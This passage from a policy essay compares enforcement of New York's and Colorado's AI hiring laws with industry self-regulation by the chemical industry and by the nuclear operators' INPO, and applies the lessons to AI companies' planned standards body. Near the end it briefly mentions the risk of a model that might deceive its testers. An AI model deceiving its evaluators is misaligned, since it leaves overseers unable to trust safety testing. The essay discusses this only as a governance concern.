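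The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Misdirected calls cannot fully explain the lack of complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, says the department received two complaints in two years. Even if three of every four complaints never reached the department, people would have made only about eight. A more likely explanation is that applicants seldom know they have anything to complain about. The city's complaint instructions ask for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant would usually learn from the employer's notice. An employer that breaks the law by sending no notice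 therefore also withholds the information applicants need to report it.

In its reply, the department said it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is a poor defence, since the department was hardly looking for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to track complaints properly, train staff and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. As a result, nobody has settled how many of the 17 were real.

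Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the department can enforce it proactively. The law's text partly supports each view. It does not limit the city to acting on complaints, but it includes no special power to demand an employer's records.

The department got a new commissioner in January 2026, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes a tougher approach to enforcement in general. The first initiatives dealt with consumer fees and subscriptions. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* also requires a study of how hiring algorithms and similar tools affect employees.

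### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went much further than New York's law. It covered "high-risk" AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities. It required companies that developed or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used them to assess their impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

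| Date | Event | When the law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the AI Act | February 2026 |
| Regular session, 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on changes | February 2026 |
| Special session, 2025 | Legislators change only the date | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |
| August to October 2026 | Attorney general drafts and revises detailed rules | 1 January 2027 |

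Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies wanted the law changed because they expected it to be expensive, and that many warned it would drive businesses out of the state. Consumer advocates wanted to keep its protections. Government Technology reported that talks between public interest and corporate groups failed during the 2025 special session, and quoted Representative Brianna Titone as saying, "Consumers want this."

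Pressure also came from outside Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws and the European agreement to delay the EU's AI Act. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that a federal lawsuit involving Elon Musk challenged the 2024 law, that the Justice Department intervened, and that a court issued an injunction.

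Both sides argued about costs without a reliable figure. As late as October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Colorado had provided no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Without one, no one can say whether the 2024 Act would have been as expensive as companies feared, or how much they saved when the state replaced it.

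### What the rewrite removed and what it settled

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that make a decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those that "materially influence" a decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None in this law |
| Checks on the system | Annual impact assessments and a risk management programme | None, though companies must keep records |
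| Liability | Joint and several | Each company answers for its own share of the fault |
| Detailed rules from the attorney general | Optional | Mandatory |

The table draws on comparisons by three law firms: Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* and Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The greatest loss is the duty of care, because it required companies to act before anyone was harmed. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

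The change in liability affects how much someone who wins a discrimination case can collect. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70 per cent at fault and the software developer 30 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the whole sum from either company. If each company pays only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the applicant gets $70,000.

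In return, people affected by a decision get more definite rights. 葉 (2026) explains in a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, that a company must tell people before it uses a covered tool to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain it and the tool's part in it. They can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a person review the decision. A 30-day deadline is easier to check than "reasonable care", which might have taken courts years to define.

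Colorado's definition also appears to be broader than New York's. A tool "materially influences" a decision if its output has more than a trivial effect on the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. Employer B, which gives the software's score a weight of 30 per cent, would probably be covered in Colorado. But neither law would make employer B test the software for bias, because Colorado no longer requires such tests and New York's requirement does not apply to employer B.

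Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation before they face a penalty, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date companies must comply. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules in the same round of comments. Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to take effect on 1 January when he wrote *A view from DC* (20 November 2026).

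### Ambiguity, conflict and missing staff

Matland's distinction between ambiguity and conflict helps explain why the two laws went wrong in different ways. New York's law defines the duties precisely, down to the formula, but is ambiguous about who must perform them. If the department hired ten more investigators, they could check published audits more carefully, but they would still need to learn how each employer that hasn't published an audit weighs its scores to establish whether the law covers it. If the law instead covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues recommend, investigators would only need to learn that the employer used one.

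The department could have done better work with the resources it had, so a shortage of staff explains less of the problem than the department suggests. The Comptroller's auditors found their 17 potential violations at companies the department had already reviewed. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for those reviews or consulted the city's technology office, whose experts were available to help. Looking for employers that publish nothing would take more people, however, because investigators would have to interview recruiters and watch demonstrations of the software.

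In Colorado, conflict is the better explanation. Nobody had begun to enforce the 2024 Act, so a lack of inspectors cannot have stopped it. In 2025, neither side could get its preferred version through the legislature, and they agreed only on a later date. Ambiguity probably made the conflict worse, because companies that did not know what reasonable care required could easily imagine that it would be expensive. Legislators reached agreement in 2026 largely by dropping the duty of care. They also left the attorney general to define how much influence counts as material, and his office has asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold, so the two sides are still arguing over the rules.

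Colorado will need skilled staff once enforcement begins, and other states have struggled to find them. Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, writes that states often pass AI laws without giving agencies the expertise, staff or money to carry them out. A 2023 California law, for example, ordered the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies used. The department emailed agencies twice and reported that they used none. Yet the state's unemployment agency used an algorithm to score each application's likelihood of fraud. That tool is hard to exclude from the high-risk category, though some of Siegel Singh's other examples, such as a chatbot for students, may not have belonged in it.

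Colorado's attorney general may get better-informed complaints than New York's department, because rejected applicants who receive an explanation of the software's role will have the information that New York's complaint instructions ask for. But an employer that wrongly decides its software has no material influence will not send that explanation, so its applicants will know as little as those in New York.

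## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Nobody knows whether New York's bias audits have made hiring fairer, because nobody compared employers covered by the law with other employers, before and after it took effect. Most AI policies lack such a comparison. Researchers have made several for the American chemical industry's voluntary code, using the toxic emissions that factories have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. They found no sign that the code reduced its members' toxic emissions. The nuclear industry also regulated itself, apparently with much better results. In 2026, the leading AI companies began planning their own self-regulatory body.

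### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that all of its roughly 180 member companies had to adopt. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

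Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, because it limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

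### Members against non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. The weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds a company could spill before it had to report an emergency. That number is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

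Big plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its sector that year, and scored each plant on the difference:

$$\text{relative emissions} = \text{actual emissions} - \text{expected emissions}$$

Suppose a plant emits 1,200 units when similar plants emit 1,000. A year later it emits 1,100, but similar plants now emit 800. The plant could advertise an 8 per cent cut in emissions, even though it has gone from 200 units above the norm to 300 above.

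Members of Responsible Care improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which looked only at changes within the same firm or facility, showed no significant difference, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is therefore unclear whether membership did any harm, but neither test showed any sign that it helped.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could point to progress. But when King and Lenox compared the years before and after the code began, they found that non-members had started cutting emissions faster while members had continued at about the same pace, perhaps because the code drew critics' attention to the companies outside it.

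Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were also more likely to be members. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, which economists call adverse selection. If nobody checks members' performance, poor performers gain the most from the respectability of membership. King and Lenox raise a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Their study also did not measure worker accidents or supplier management, where the code might have done more good.

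### What outside certification added

In 2002 an industry representative named Yosie told critics that the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a "modernized management system", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also had to get certificates from outside auditors. King and Lenox had hoped for outside verification, and the new requirement let researchers test whether that was what the programme had lacked.

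Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions with those of other plants, adjusting for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They detected no average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Because accidents are rare, they could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to explain this way, because plants report emissions every year.

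The most likely explanation is that the certifiers examined management systems. A company can have an excellent system for setting goals and recording progress while emitting about as much as before. Edelman found the same problem with courts that accepted an employer's procedures as proof of fair treatment. The audits that Illinois will require could also have this problem, as could those planned under the September 2026 accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work.

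Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and nearly 1,200 audited facilities. It does not compare members with other companies, so a reader cannot tell whether members made larger cuts than non-members.

### The 33/50 programme and the problem of the baseline

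The EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme, which ran from 1991 to 1995, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, it set clear targets for results. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began, and its national totals included companies that never took part.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make.

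| Releases | 1988 | 1991 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that joins | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Similar company that does not | 100 | 80 | 60 |

The company that joined the programme met the target exactly, but it made 20 points of its 50-point cut before the programme existed. The other company's record suggests that the first would have cut another 20 points without joining. The programme therefore accounts for at most 10 points, a fifth of the total. Even those may have another cause, such as a manager who was keen both to join and to cut pollution.

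The real programme may have added more than that. One estimate, based on about 20,000 facilities, is that participation reduced toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals by as much as 66 per cent while the programme lasted. The EPA's totals could not have shown this effect. Finding it required comparing participants with other companies, and nobody has made that comparison for the AI pledges.

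### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. They pay for and oversee it, but they gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members", according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants.

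INPO sends teams to inspect how each plant is run. Devanney, a commentator with a low opinion of the NRC's inspectors, describes INPO's as experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades privately to the chief executives of the member companies. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face colleagues who know about it and have reason to be annoyed.

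Nuclear operators have a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants because, as Reddy explains, the federal Price-Anderson Act makes every operator pay extra insurance premiums if a major accident happens at any plant. Suppose 25 operators would split a $5 billion bill equally, at $200 million each. If inspections cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, they would save each operator an expected $1 million a year, mostly by making accidents at other companies' plants less likely. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is largely mandatory in practice.

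INPO can also turn to the government regulator, the NRC, which Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, which the NRC could then inspect for itself, and that in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Although this happened only twice in about twenty years, the possibility gives plant managers a good reason to fix problems first.

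### How good the evidence for INPO is

Rees concluded in 1994 that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, also consider industry bodies key to better safety in nuclear power and aviation. INPO's Jeff Place calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" but gives most of the credit to the plants' own teams (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

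No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence for self-regulation than it seems. If 100 reactors ran for 40 years, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of a meltdown every year, we would expect one meltdown, but there would be a 37 per cent chance of none. The record is therefore compatible with different levels of risk. Researchers also cannot repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members, because every operator belongs to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island too, so any improvement in safety may not be due to INPO.

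INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up for years while INPO and the NRC were visiting the plant. Because INPO keeps its grades private, outsiders can't check how well the grades predict trouble.

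So the evidence that Responsible Care achieved little is much stronger than the evidence that INPO achieved a lot. I would still bet on INPO's design, as would most people who have studied both, but I could be wrong.

### What INPO had that Responsible Care lacked

| | Responsible Care to 2004 | Responsible Care from 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Outside certifiers | Experienced plant operators |
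| What they look at | Progress in adopting the code | Mainly the management system | How the plant is run |
| What a poor performer risks | Gentle pressure from other members | Its certificate, which membership requires | Embarrassment, insurance trouble and a report to a regulator that can shut the plant |
| What one member's accident costs the others | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation and money |
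| Measured result | Members improved no faster than non-members | No detectable effect of certification | Industry improved, but with no comparison group |

The middle column shows that a voluntary code needs more than an outside auditor. King and Lenox thought it needed "informed outsiders" who could also impose penalties. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later added that it needs a place to renegotiate the rules. INPO's history suggests that inspectors should also examine the work itself, and that members should lose money when another member fails. INPO had all these advantages at once, so nobody can say which mattered most.

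### The AI companies' plan for a standards body

At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight with companies through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised leaders to accept the proposal, provided that government and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a fuller plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models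 would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers could not see in advance, and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

This plan meets several of the conditions. Expert testers would examine the models directly, and in the second stage a company that failed the tests would lose access to the American market. But Hassabis wrote only that the second stage "could quickly follow" the first, and did not say who would decide when the tests were ready. The White House commitments of 2023 were also supposed to last only until regulation replaced them.

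Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic broadly agreed with Hassabis about outside testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and he reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). A draft executive order then stalled inside the administration. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 and tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

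The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had specified its enforcement powers. The companies had modelled it on FINRA, but without the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA and lets it fine or expel them. On the evidence from the chemical industry, a body without such powers would probably produce good documents but little change in behaviour.

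Its membership is also uncertain. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, says the working group did not expect to assess Meta's models in the first round and had not decided whether the body would run tests itself. Some people in the industry feared that it would shut out competitors, especially those that publish their model weights. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing trade association, said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public worry. If this body were created for that reason, it would be a symbolic policy.

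Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Permission alone would not give the organisation the backing of a regulator that can penalise companies. The companies could provide that backing by agreeing that the organisation will report serious failures to authorities that already have some power over them, such as California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office. INPO's arrangement with the NRC worked in much this way, although the NRC knows reactors better than either of those authorities knows AI models.

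### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology, on subjects ranging from weapons treaties to domestic safety rules. INPO is a closer parallel to voluntary AI commitments than a weapons treaty is, but its circumstances were unusually favourable.

A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so inspectors can return and check whether the staff have fixed the problems found last time. An AI developer may replace its best model within months. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every three months at first, so the body would constantly be judging new models with new tests. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests that this would be hard even with plenty of money.

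Regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so a company lost little by explaining to another how it had prevented a leak. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer from a rival company who inspected an unreleased model could learn its secrets. An inspection body for AI would therefore need its own permanent experts, and would have to hire them from the companies it tests or compete with those companies' salaries. Unless the government authorised it, an agreement between rivals to slow down might also break antitrust law, which helped keep Responsible Care's penalties mild.

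No law makes AI developers share the cost of one another's accidents. Congress could create such a duty, but insurers would have to price the risk, which requires some agreement about how to measure it. Chemists can weigh a plant's arsenic emissions, but nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of a model that might help someone build a weapon or deceive its testers. Incident counts depend on which incidents people notice and report.

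Critics of Responsible Care could make their case only because federal law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had signed the code. California collects reports of serious AI incidents but keeps them confidential. Nobody will be able to tell whether joining the new body makes a company safer unless both members and non-members have to publish comparable figures, starting before it opens.
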